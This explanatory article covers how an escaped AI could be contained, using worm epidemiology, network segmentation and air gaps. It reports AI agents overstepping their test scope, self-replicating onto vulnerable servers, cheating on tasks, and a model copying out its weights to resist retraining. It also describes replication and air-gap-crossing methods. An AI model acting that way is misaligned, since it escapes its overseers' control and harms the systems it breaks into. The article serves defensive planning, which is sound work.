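# Containing an escaped AI by isolation, network limits and social coordination

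## What an escaped AI needs to keep running

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's researchers had not intended this, and the company called the incident "unprecedented", Scientific American reported.

Here, an agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computers, for instance by running commands. An escaped AI is an AI system running on machines, or through accounts, that its developer does not control and did not authorise. Containment means stopping an escaped AI from spreading and acting freely, even if copies survive. Eradication means removing every working copy, which is much harder to confirm because someone has to establish that no copy remains on any disk.

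*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats containment and "threat neutralization" as successive steps. Containment comes first because it stops the damage from growing, though the contained system may continue to exist for a while. If the authorities lift the measures while a working copy survives, they face roughly the same problem again. The only sure alternative to neutralization that Gruetzemacher offers is to keep some or all of the measures in place indefinitely, which is a grim prospect if that means leaving a network disconnected.

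Escape is also different from loss of control, a term that appears in laws and company policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as cases where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or a group of them, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". An escaped AI that a cloud company could quickly switch off does not meet this definition. A system that nobody dares switch off might meet it even if it has never left its developer's servers. Gruetzemacher separates the two kinds of case in the definition, because people can plan a response to the extremely costly ones but can only work in advance to prevent the impossible ones.

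### Four events that go by one name

News reports have used "rogue" and "escaped" for quite different things. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four of them.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Anything on the internet is exposed to this in principle, and Sourbut adds that ingenuity or some inside help can sometimes breach even an air-gapped machine, which has no network connection. Human criminals break into systems every day. Sourbut puts the damage from all cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but still considers it largely manageable. Breaking out means leaving the environment in which the developer meant to confine the system, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off space for testing), and the July agents both broke in and broke out.

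Full escape, in which the AI itself comes to run somewhere its developer cannot reach, matters most for containment. In infiltration from inside, an AI that already works within an organisation uses its position against that organisation. In October 2026 Sourbut classed both as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

The difference between a full escape and a break-in is where the model runs. If a model in its developer's data centre attacks a company elsewhere, the developer can end the attack by shutting down its own servers, provided somebody notices. Once the model runs on other people's machines, the developer can no longer stop it this way.

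An AI can also act on outsiders without breaking out of its sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 trials with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. Scientific American reports that the institute counted 19 actions, in 10 of the trials, that went beyond the intended scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single trial. Agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. They also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have reused. A full escape would require, among other things, accounts that remain after the trial ends. No agent broke out of the sandbox, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

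*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, places three incidents of that summer, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 of the institute's own scale for loss-of-control risk. That fits Sourbut's reading that the models took real actions against real systems, which nobody had specifically authorised, but that no AI was running independently of its maker.

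Infiltration has had less public attention. The evaluation organisation METR has studied whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside the companies that build them, running without permission on the companies' own computers. The motive could come from ordinary training. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, training rewards models for solving a problem by whatever means they can find, or for convincing people that they have solved it, and METR saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. A rogue deployment starts inside the company's defences. It is not strictly an escaped AI while the company still controls the machines, though it could lead to an escape.

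### Weights, addresses and the companies behind them

To keep running, an escaped AI would need suitable hardware and a copy of its weights, the very large collection of numbers adjusted during training. A language model normally cannot read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to the file system where they are stored could copy the file and start a new instance of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if it also includes the application code and the runtime environment, the supporting software that the model needs.

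The file containing a model's weights need not be enormous. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop drive. Qwen is an open-weight model, which means its maker has published the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers only exchange messages with those servers. Since anyone can already get a copy of an open-weight model, no one needs to steal it and it doesn't need to escape. The concern is who runs it and with what instructions.

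A running copy then has to communicate over the internet. An IP address is the number other machines use to send it data. A domain name, such as example.org, is a readable label that a public directory translates into an IP address. A cloud provider rents out computers in its own data centres, usually by the hour; the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A network operator, such as a household's internet provider, runs the cables, masts and routers that carry the traffic. To restrict the copy, the cloud provider can stop a rented machine, the company that registered a domain name can suspend it, and the network operator can refuse to carry traffic to or from an IP address.

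Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" for an advanced AI: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. The AI would need all five to function at global scale, though some of them could be enough for it to survive in one place or region. Gruetzemacher orders them roughly by how much collateral damage shutting them down would do, from least to most, so a government would want to start with data centres and shut down the power grid last.

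The five needs matter over very different timescales. A computer stops at once without power but may run for years without a factory to make its successor. Robots and production therefore matter little to an AI that escapes into today's economy, because people already build the chips, replace the failed disks and keep the generators running, mostly without knowing or caring what a given server computes. They would matter to an AI trying to operate without people.

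An escaped AI therefore also depends on human help, which it usually needs money to get. The sums can be small. Air and colleagues give cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the single graphics processor (GPU) that their smaller models needed and $5 to $8 for the pair that ran the 122-billion-parameter Qwen. Running one copy continuously thus costs roughly $700 to $1,500 a month for a small model and perhaps $3,600 to $5,800 for the larger Qwen. The most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. An AI that breaks into a machine pays nothing, but the owner may notice that an expensive processor is busy with someone else's work.

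Some cloud providers require paying customers to prove their identity. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* said that AI models could not reliably pass these checks, but a person could pass them on an AI's behalf. Some people might help knowingly, and the report mentions malicious intent, the belief that less human control over AI would be good, and emotional attachment to a particular system as possible motives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as a route to loss of control, and an AI released this way would have a human ally from the start.

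### METR's model of rogue replication, and the evidence since

METR's November 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* combined these needs into one scenario. It treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat from criminals using AI as a tool. In this scenario, someone steals, leaks or publishes a model's weights, or the model copies them out itself. The agents then obtain money, buy computing power with it and run more copies of themselves, which can bring in more money. The copies withstand attempts to shut them down and, once there are many of them, cause large-scale harm.

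In 2024 the case that an escaped AI could keep itself running was a chain of arguments, and no model could complete every step. Researchers have since tested some of the steps, copying most thoroughly. Air and colleagues review the earlier work. In a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. RepliBench, a set of tests published the same year, split replication into 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of them. AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

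Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the steps together. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a complete, working copy of a model there. The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The last column below counts those refusals as failures, which lowers GPT-5.4's rate considerably.

| Model | Released | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
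|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The Claude and GPT models had to install Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own. Their scores therefore measure how well they can break into a machine and set up a model on it. They don't show that Claude or GPT could get its own weights out of its maker's data centre. The open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one processor, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs it did not refuse. In a further trial, it started in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines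 in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next target, and no human intervened after the first prompt.

These results establish only part of METR's chain. Each target server had one planted weakness and none of the usual defences, and the prompt gave the agent the target's address. Every target also had a processor able to run the model, and few machines on the open internet have one. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, poorly defended machines like these is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. Their agents also did not have to earn money or survive attempts to remove them. Both companies have since released newer models, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what current systems can do on this task than as an estimate.

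Two reviews of the wider evidence are cautious. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well each measured what it set out to measure and how far its results would carry over to real use. They rated autonomous replication "Speculative", their lowest grade, because the only two studies they had on it conflicted. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the 2026 models in the Palisade experiments. They also note that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, a problem that newer data will not remove. For example, nobody could responsibly release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see how long it lasts. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the findings so far as evidence about component capabilities,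 not evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report* was firmer in February, judging that agents lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation and that the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large". That judgement depends on agents' abilities, which are growing quickly. According to the report, the length of task that agents can complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Air and colleagues, writing three months later, put the doubling time at roughly four months.

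A system that can copy itself may never try to. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured ability rose. But models have tried when researchers gave them a reason. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. The lack of spontaneous attempts offers some reassurance about accidents but very little about deliberate release, because a person can supply a motive in one prompt, as the Palisade researchers did.

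AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies while models' measured ability to do it has risen. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. They also report that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

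### Survival at the margins

Critics of METR's model accept that an AI might escape, but their main objection is that it would then have to operate at the fringes of human society while people constantly tried to find it and cut it off. Whatever it did to grow would leave traces, and a larger population of AIs would leave more of them. If it raised money through crime, it would attract the attention of police forces and intelligence agencies that have fought botnets (networks of hijacked computers) for decades. Lawful AI companies would have vastly more processors and would keep improving their models, so the escaped AIs would fall further behind. Some critics also argue that an AI skilled enough to survive all this would already have been dangerous inside the company that built it, with the access the company gave it, so escape is the wrong thing to watch for.

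METR looked for a decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication and found none. It could not identify any single obstacle that would reliably stop sufficiently capable agents. This leaves open how likely they are to get past all the obstacles in turn. Later experiments have strengthened METR's conclusion about copying, but its conclusion about money and long-term survival is still mostly a judgement.

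The objection is weakest against an AI that pays its bills and breaks no obvious law. A cloud provider reacts quickly to an unpaid invoice, but it has less reason to act on a stranger's claim that a customer in good standing is an escaped AI, and it is not clear which law would require it to. The AI could still be stopped, since a provider can drop a customer who threatens its reputation, a payment company can apply pressure, and a developer whose weights someone has taken can go to court. But in each case somebody has to identify the system and then decide to act.

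The two sides are, to a fair extent, arguing about different outcomes. The critics mostly doubt that escaped AIs could become numerous or powerful. People who take METR's side often concede this and accept that the world could keep such systems away from most of its processors, but they doubt that anyone could remove them all. Both sides can be right, since an AI that survives with little hardware and under constant pursuit is contained but not eradicated. It stays contained only as long as the pursuit continues.

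Two of Gruetzemacher's scenarios show what could determine whether an escaped AI can be shut down. In the "self-exfiltration window", a highly capable system has just become independent and still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. In the "ARA (autonomous replication and adaptation) swarm", many copies of a less capable system have spread across cloud servers and consumer devices. The copies are unsophisticated, but together they are very hard to root out. The critics' picture of a hunted fugitive fits the first scenario well, and METR's worry fits the second. The window closes once the system has set up redundant copies, so a shutdown that would have worked on the first day may no longer stop it.

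## How fast and how widely a response must act

How long an escaped AI can still be shut down depends mostly on how quickly it copies itself. Nobody has yet observed an escaped AI doing this in the wild, so the nearest evidence comes from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves over a network without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first well-known example. Worm researchers have borrowed most of their mathematics from epidemiology.

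### Growth and the coverage threshold

Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that a worm has infected. In the simplest model, each infected machine reaches other vulnerable machines at an average rate β, but an attempt only counts if it lands on a machine that is still clean. The infected share then changes as

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The infection follows logistic growth. At the start i is tiny, so 1 − i is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/β. Later, more and more of the worm's attempts hit machines it has already infected, and the curve flattens towards 100%. The early phase matters most to a responder, because each doubling time of delay doubles the number of machines to clean.

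This equation has no term for removing the worm, so even a very slow worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine. Suppose instead that owners clean infected machines at a rate γ. Each machine then stays infected for an average time of 1/γ. While almost all other machines are still vulnerable, it infects an average of R0 = β/γ of them, where R0 is called the reproduction number. The outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

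If a containment measure perfectly protects a share c of the machines (its coverage), each infected machine infects only R0(1 − c) others. Growth stops only if that number is below 1, so c must exceed 1 − 1/R0. Coverage must be above 80% for an R0 of 5 and above 98% for an R0 of 50.

Real measures don't block every attempt, so they must cover more machines. If a measure blocks only 90% of the attempts on the machines that have it, an R0 of 5 requires about 89% coverage, and for an R0 of 50 even full coverage would not be enough. Coverage below the threshold still slows the spread. A perfect measure with 95% coverage cuts β to a twentieth, so a worm that used to double every hour would take at least 20 hours to double.

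The values of 5 and 50 are only illustrations. Nobody has measured R0 for copies of an AI model spreading between machines. *AgentWorm* (2026) comes closest, but it deals with malicious instructions that pass between AI agents, while the models stay in place. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and multiplies this by the attack's success rate, 40% to 84% depending on the model, to get an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2, which counts only the new infections from a single cycle. If operators reset only 5% of the infected agents per cycle, each infection lasts much longer, and *AgentWorm* puts R0 at 21 to 32. The coverage needed to stop an outbreak is 50% to 76% for the lower R0 range and 95% to 97% for the higher one. An R0 is therefore of little use to a planner who doesn't know how long a machine stays infected.

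### The simulated quarantine of Code Red

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used the outbreak to work out what any containment system would have to achieve, whatever its technology. Their simulated worm tries ten random internet addresses per second. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, and 360,000 of them belong to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find a victim.

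Moore and colleagues called a response completely effective if it held the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They required this in 95% of their runs, because a worm that makes a few lucky hits early gets far ahead of the average. Without containment, the worm had infected an average of 55% of the vulnerable machines after four hours, but more than 80% in about one run in twenty.

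They compared two responses. In blacklisting, defenders circulate the addresses of infected machines and everyone drops traffic from them. In content filtering, defenders circulate a signature, a recognisable piece of the worm's code, and everyone drops traffic containing it. With every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting worked only if each infected machine was listed within 20 minutes. This matches the 20-minute limit above, because a machine blocked sooner infects fewer than one other on average, which keeps R0 below 1. Any longer delay only postponed the full outbreak. Content filtering could take up to two hours and still work, because a single signature stops all the copies at once.

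Faster worms leave defenders less time to respond. To hold infection to 10% against a worm making 100 attempts per second, defenders had to start blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

These results assumed that every network would take part, which nobody expected. Moore and colleagues reran the Code Red simulation on a map of the internet's actual networks, with filtering starting after two hours, and varied who took part. When a random 75% of networks filtered the traffic entering and leaving their customers' systems, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest internet providers worked much better, with far fewer participants. When the top 20 filtered everything that crossed their networks, most vulnerable machines escaped infection, and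 when the top 40 did so, the worm reached less than 5%.

The big providers are so effective because they carry other networks' traffic as well as their own. The ten largest were on almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Coverage for this kind of measure should therefore be judged by the share of paths, because the number of organisations can be very misleading. In the simulations, 100 large providers contained slow worms better than over 5,000 ordinary networks did.

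A faster worm can get through a smaller gap in filtering. Filters at 100 providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but a worm making 100 attempts per second still infected at least 18% of the machines within a day, even if the filters came on in less than a second.

The exact figures apply to the internet of 2001. Traffic takes different routes today, and most of it is encrypted, so a provider in the middle can no longer simply search it for a signature. The simulated filters also never blocked anything by mistake. A few well-placed networks probably still matter more than thousands of others, and the last percent of paths probably still matters a great deal. Engineers alone can't get 40 competing companies to act within two hours.

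### Slammer, the fast extreme

*Internet Quarantine* had not yet come out when a worm faster than most of its scenarios arrived. Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003, and in its first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement group. It reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, at least 75,000 in all, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Code Red had taken a comparatively leisurely 37 minutes to double. (The simulated version of Code Red doubled in about 14 minutes, so the real one would have given defenders somewhat more time than the simulations suggest.)

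Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and could infect a machine without waiting for a reply. An infected machine could therefore send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 per second early in the outbreak. After three minutes growth slowed, largely because the worm had clogged the networks it was using.

Many sites were filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is fast by ordinary standards. The worm was easy to filter because it used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel might have done more damage than the worm did. The filters relieved the congested networks, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* concludes that they did nothing to limit the spread. Nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected when the first filters came on, although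 Microsoft had published a patch about six months earlier.

### Why an AI would spread differently

An AI that carries its own weights cannot move as fast as the Slammer worm. A one-terabyte file of weights is eight trillion bits, so transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Slammer's packet would take about three millionths of a second on the same connection.

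A smaller model, such as the 119-gigabyte Qwen model from the Palisade experiments, would take about 16 minutes to transfer at that speed. Air and colleagues found that a complete replication, including the break-in and setup, took 30 to 60 minutes, and their chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. They compare this with the median of ten days that a company takes to detect an intrusion. That figure covers break-ins of every kind, and an owner might notice a hijacked graphics processor sooner, but manual clean-up would probably still be too slow to keep up with the copying.

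An AI copying itself to another machine does not always have to transfer its weights from the original one. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, without anyone suggesting it. This may be quicker, but it also lets the company hosting the file refuse the download.

Scarce hardware also slows an AI down, because a copy has to search longer for each suitable target, which lowers β in the model above. Failed attempts lower β too. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen installed a working copy in 19% of its runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, excluding runs in which it refused. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs an average of about 17 attempts to produce one new copy, so R0 is above 1 only if it can make more attempts than that before someone shuts it down.

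An AI that can adapt its attacks is harder to contain than a conventional worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks and loses all its targets once a few flaws are patched. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it meets. The model was an ordinary open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single processor. In each of 15 trials, they released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, made up of Linux servers, Windows systems and internet-connected devices, and let it run for seven days without human help.

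On average the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself onto 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs the copies reached a seventh generation. Only 306 of 954 attempts ended with a working copy, but when one copy failed on a difficult machine, another would try it again later. Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. Given the public information about these weaknesses, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Anyone relying on a patch would therefore have to install it soon after the weakness becomes known.

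The worm could also infect machines without a graphics processor, where its copy sent queries to a model running on another infected machine. A shortage of graphics processors would therefore limit how much computing such a worm can do more directly than how many machines it can occupy.

It was slow, however, taking about five days to reach half the network, or roughly one doubling every 30 hours. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of model calls that each target required, and they expect the time to shrink as models and hardware improve. Growth was also roughly linear at first, not exponential as the logistic model predicts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of 30 AI assistants that passed malicious instructions to one another through shared documents. The limit there was how often people exchanged documents. It would be unwise to base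 a defence on linear growth, because an exponential phase would be hard to detect in populations of about 30.

The test network favoured the worm because every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had active defences, and each could reach all the others. The main experiments also ran the model on a shared pool of processors, so the five days do not include the time to install it on new hardware. In a separate test, that step succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and newer models are considerably better at this kind of work. The 62% is therefore not a forecast for a real company's network, though the finding that no single patch would have stopped the worm is more likely to apply there.

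Adaptation could also make content filtering, the defenders' better tool, less effective. Moore and colleagues noted that a worm that changes its form for every machine would need a new signature each time, so filtering would work no better than blacklisting. In the Code Red case, this would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes. The Palisade copies varied in this way without being told to hide. They moved their weights by several methods and set themselves up differently on each machine. Large model files also cross AI companies' networks every day, so the transfers don't stand out much. An escaped AI would probably leave responders hours or days, compared with seconds for Slammer, but they would have to find many more different things to block.

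### Regrowth from the survivors

Suppose a response removes 99% of the copies and then ends. Assuming the remaining 1% double every week, they need log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to return to the old level, which takes less than seven weeks. A more thorough clean-up gains little time by itself, since removing 99.9% of the copies would add only 3.3 weeks. If the survivors doubled only once a month, they would need more than six months to return, and keeping R0(1 − c) below 1 would prevent their return.

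One percent is not a pessimistic estimate of how many infected machines a response would miss. The vulnerability that Code Red exploited took 16 days to fix on most of the machines it had attacked, and thousands still had it after six weeks. Slammer's constant traffic made infected machines easier to detect. Its investigators believe that if it had stopped after ten minutes and lain dormant, many of those machines might never have been found.

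Cleaning a machine without closing the hole the AI came in through does not help for long, because a surviving copy can infect it again. If responders keep cleaning this way and nothing else changes, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, which is also the formula for the coverage threshold. With an R0 of 5, four out of five machines would be infected at any given time.

The regrowth example assumes that a small population grows as readily as a large one, which may be wrong. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of agents that loses a fixed share of its members in each period and gains new ones when an attempt to acquire more computers succeeds. If the agents work separately, the size of the population makes no difference. If they share what they discover, a larger group succeeds more often, and there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks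 on its own. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents working together succeed in 10% of their attempts but need to succeed in 20% to replace their losses. The success rate rises slowly with the number of agents, and the population becomes self-sustaining at about 463. Crawley and Tanaka mean this as a warning to companies that test a few agents and then deploy thousands, but the same threshold could help containment. If it held, a response that cut 10,000 copies to 100 would not have to find the rest, because they would die out. A response that cut 100,000 copies to 1,000 would leave enough for the population to grow back.

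These numbers are invented for illustration, and Crawley and Tanaka do not know whether any real population of agents is near such a threshold. Published data on how OpenAI's agents perform in teams at hacking-related tasks cover only teams of up to 16 agents. The threshold also depends on the responders, because the model's loss rate includes the copies they shut down. If the responders relaxed after their success and the losses fell by half, 10% would be enough to break even. The critical size in the example would then drop from 463 agents to 16, and the hundred survivors would start to increase in number again.

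## Isolating machines and dividing networks

How far an escaped AI can spread depends on how many machines each copy can reach. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, each of the 33 machines could reach all the others. If the researchers had divided the network into three parts of 11 machines, with no traffic between them, a worm released in one part could have taken over at most 11, however skilled it was. Isolation sets this limit even if defenders don't know how the intruder attacks, which is useful against an AI that works out a new attack for each machine.

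The mildest form of isolation is to filter a machine's connections with a firewall, a program or device that allows some kinds of traffic and blocks the rest. Engineers can also segment a whole network, dividing it into parts and allowing only listed kinds of traffic between them. An air gap removes every network connection, and cutting the power stops the machine. The stronger steps leave an intruder fewer ways out but cause more disruption.

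| Step | Who must act | What they must know beforehand | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered connections | Whoever administers the machine or its firewall | Which traffic the machine needs | Anything missing from the list |
| Segmentation | Network engineers and the organisation's suppliers | An inventory of machines and a map of the connections between them | Direct access between departments and by suppliers |
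| Air gap | Engineers, and staff who take over tasks by hand | All of the above, plus a tested manual fallback for each automatic process that crosses the gap | Remote work, automatic updates and data exchange |
| No power | The site's operator or a power company | Where the machine is, what else runs there and how the backup supply works | Everything on the site |

The most detailed official advice on these steps concerns operational technology, the computers that run pumps, turbines and other physical equipment. The main guide is *CI Fortify* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published in July with American and other partners. The agencies had foreign states and criminals in mind, but the directorate's announcement, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, also lists advanced AI among the technologies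 that make attackers more capable.

Engineers isolate machines and divide networks to keep intruders out of a vital system, but containing an escaped AI also means keeping it in. These aims can conflict. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that all connections start inside the protected network, so that the network never has to accept one from outside. An AI already inside could use this arrangement to get out. To keep it in, engineers would also have to list the outside addresses that each machine may contact and block all others.

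### Dividing a water utility's network

A water utility serving a medium-sized town might have two networks. The office network handles email and billing and connects the staff's laptops. The control network links sensors, control-room screens and controllers, small computers that run the pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. The pump manufacturer also logs in from its own network to diagnose faults.

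If a billing clerk's laptop and the chlorine pumps are on one undivided network, an AI that takes over the laptop may be able to send commands to the pumps. The NCSC warns that a contractor who connects to an undivided network to service one device could reach all the others, so an AI that takes over the pump maker's account might be able to do the same.

Before the engineers can divide the network, they have to find out what is on it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises them to start with the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and with the customers who most depend on it, such as a hospital. They then map every connection to those systems and record who owns each end, what information it carries and how soon they would need it back after an outage. Some connections are easy to miss, and an intruder can use an unsecured radio link even if it isn't on any diagram.

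The engineers then put a buffer zone between the control network and everything else. Their firewalls refuse all traffic by default and allow only the following:

- Each sensor sends readings to its own controller.
- Control-room computers read from the controllers and send them commands.
- The control network sends copies of its readings to a server in the buffer zone.
- Office computers read those copies for billing and reports, but cannot send anything to the control network.
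- The pump maker's technician connects to a gateway in the buffer zone, which relays the session to one pump controller during an agreed maintenance period.
- The control network exchanges reservoir levels with a neighbouring utility that shares a pipeline.

An AI on the clerk's laptop can now read copies of the flow readings and ruin the billing, but it must exploit a further weakness to reach a pump. The technician's gateway is the most exposed point, because it is the only way for someone outside to send commands to the equipment. The NCSC recommends opening such connections only when someone needs them, and keeping the gateway's software up to date.

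The division is only as secure as the equipment that enforces it. The cheap method is a virtual network, in which office and control traffic share the same switches and the switches' settings keep them apart, so an intruder who gains control of the settings can remove the division. The Australian Signals Directorate calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a stopgap. It wants vital systems to have their own switches, routers and computers. Pumping stations many miles apart often have to share a telephone company's lines. In those cases, the directorate recommends treating the line as hostile and encrypting all traffic on it. Encryption stops an intruder from reading or altering the traffic, but the station still loses contact if the line goes down.

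### Disconnecting the utility in an emergency

Suppose the utility learns that an escaped AI is breaking into office networks in the region. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a five-step plan for a fictitious electricity company, and a water utility could follow much the same order:

1. Engineers switch off remote access to the control network. Staff can no longer adjust pumps from home, and the pump maker has to send a technician by road.
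2. They switch off access from desks in the office, so anyone who needs the control system has to go to the control room.
3. They cut every remaining link between the office and control networks. Bills run on estimates, and someone telephones through the readings that the office cannot do without.
4. They cut the less important links to other utilities.
5. They cut everything else. The operators now agree reservoir levels with their neighbour by telephone.

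The utility should decide in advance what will trigger each step. The early steps cause little disruption, so a government warning might be enough to trigger them, while the last might require evidence that the AI has reached the office network.

Step 3 is the most likely to cause unexpected problems. A server on the office network may check the control room's passwords, keep its clocks in time or hold its backups. The operators might then protect the pumps from the AI but lock themselves out as well. Testing one system at a time may not reveal such dependencies, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and checking regularly during the emergency that no route between the networks has reopened.

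Some data may have to keep flowing because losing it would be unsafe. For these cases the NCSC suggests a data diode, whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. The utility could keep sending out its readings while nothing came in. But if it suspected that the AI was already in the control network, it should not leave an outgoing diode in place.

The Australian Signals Directorate's earlier document of the same name, *CI Fortify* (2025), set a target of three months in isolation without losing critical services. That is a long time to run a water supply with telephones and extra staff. Security updates arrive late, and every other utility in the region may need the same technicians, fuel and chemicals. Three months might still be too short, because copies of the AI missed by a response elsewhere could multiply again before then.

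Without such preparation, an organisation may have to stop its service altogether. In 2021 attackers got into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down the entire 8,850-kilometre pipeline as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The American Hospital Association (2026) describes the American version of the isolation programme as a way to keep essential services running during an emergency instead of closing them completely.

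Disconnection may also come too late. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, tells operators to assume that attackers will already have some access to their control networks. Cutting the outside links would still help against an AI, because any copy that relied on a model running elsewhere would lose access to it. But a program that the AI had left behind with fixed instructions would keep running. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems completely from offline backups.

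### How air gaps fail

In the best-known failure of an air gap, which came to light in 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 malware frameworks, including Stuxnet, that attackers had built to cross air gaps. SecurityWeek reported that all 17 targeted Windows and spied in some way, and that most relied on malicious files on USB drives. The oldest sample dated from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014.

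Attackers have continued to use this method. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal stole information from air-gapped systems of European governments at least three times, again with USB drives. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes a USB worm that runs only on machines in Thailand. The researchers suspect that its makers want to reach air-gapped government networks there.

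In most of these cases a person carried the malware across the air gap, because people working behind one still need files from outside. Long isolation increases this risk because staff start using drives to bring in data they used to receive over the network, and the machine that scans the drives for malware may have stopped receiving updates.

Air gaps are still useful. ESET says they offer extra protection but are "not a silver bullet". Seventeen frameworks in about fifteen years are few compared with the malware that attacks connected machines, and ESET attributes them to nation-states. Attacking an air-gapped machine seems to have taken so many resources that few others tried, although the count excludes any undiscovered frameworks. Capable AI may reduce the resources needed.

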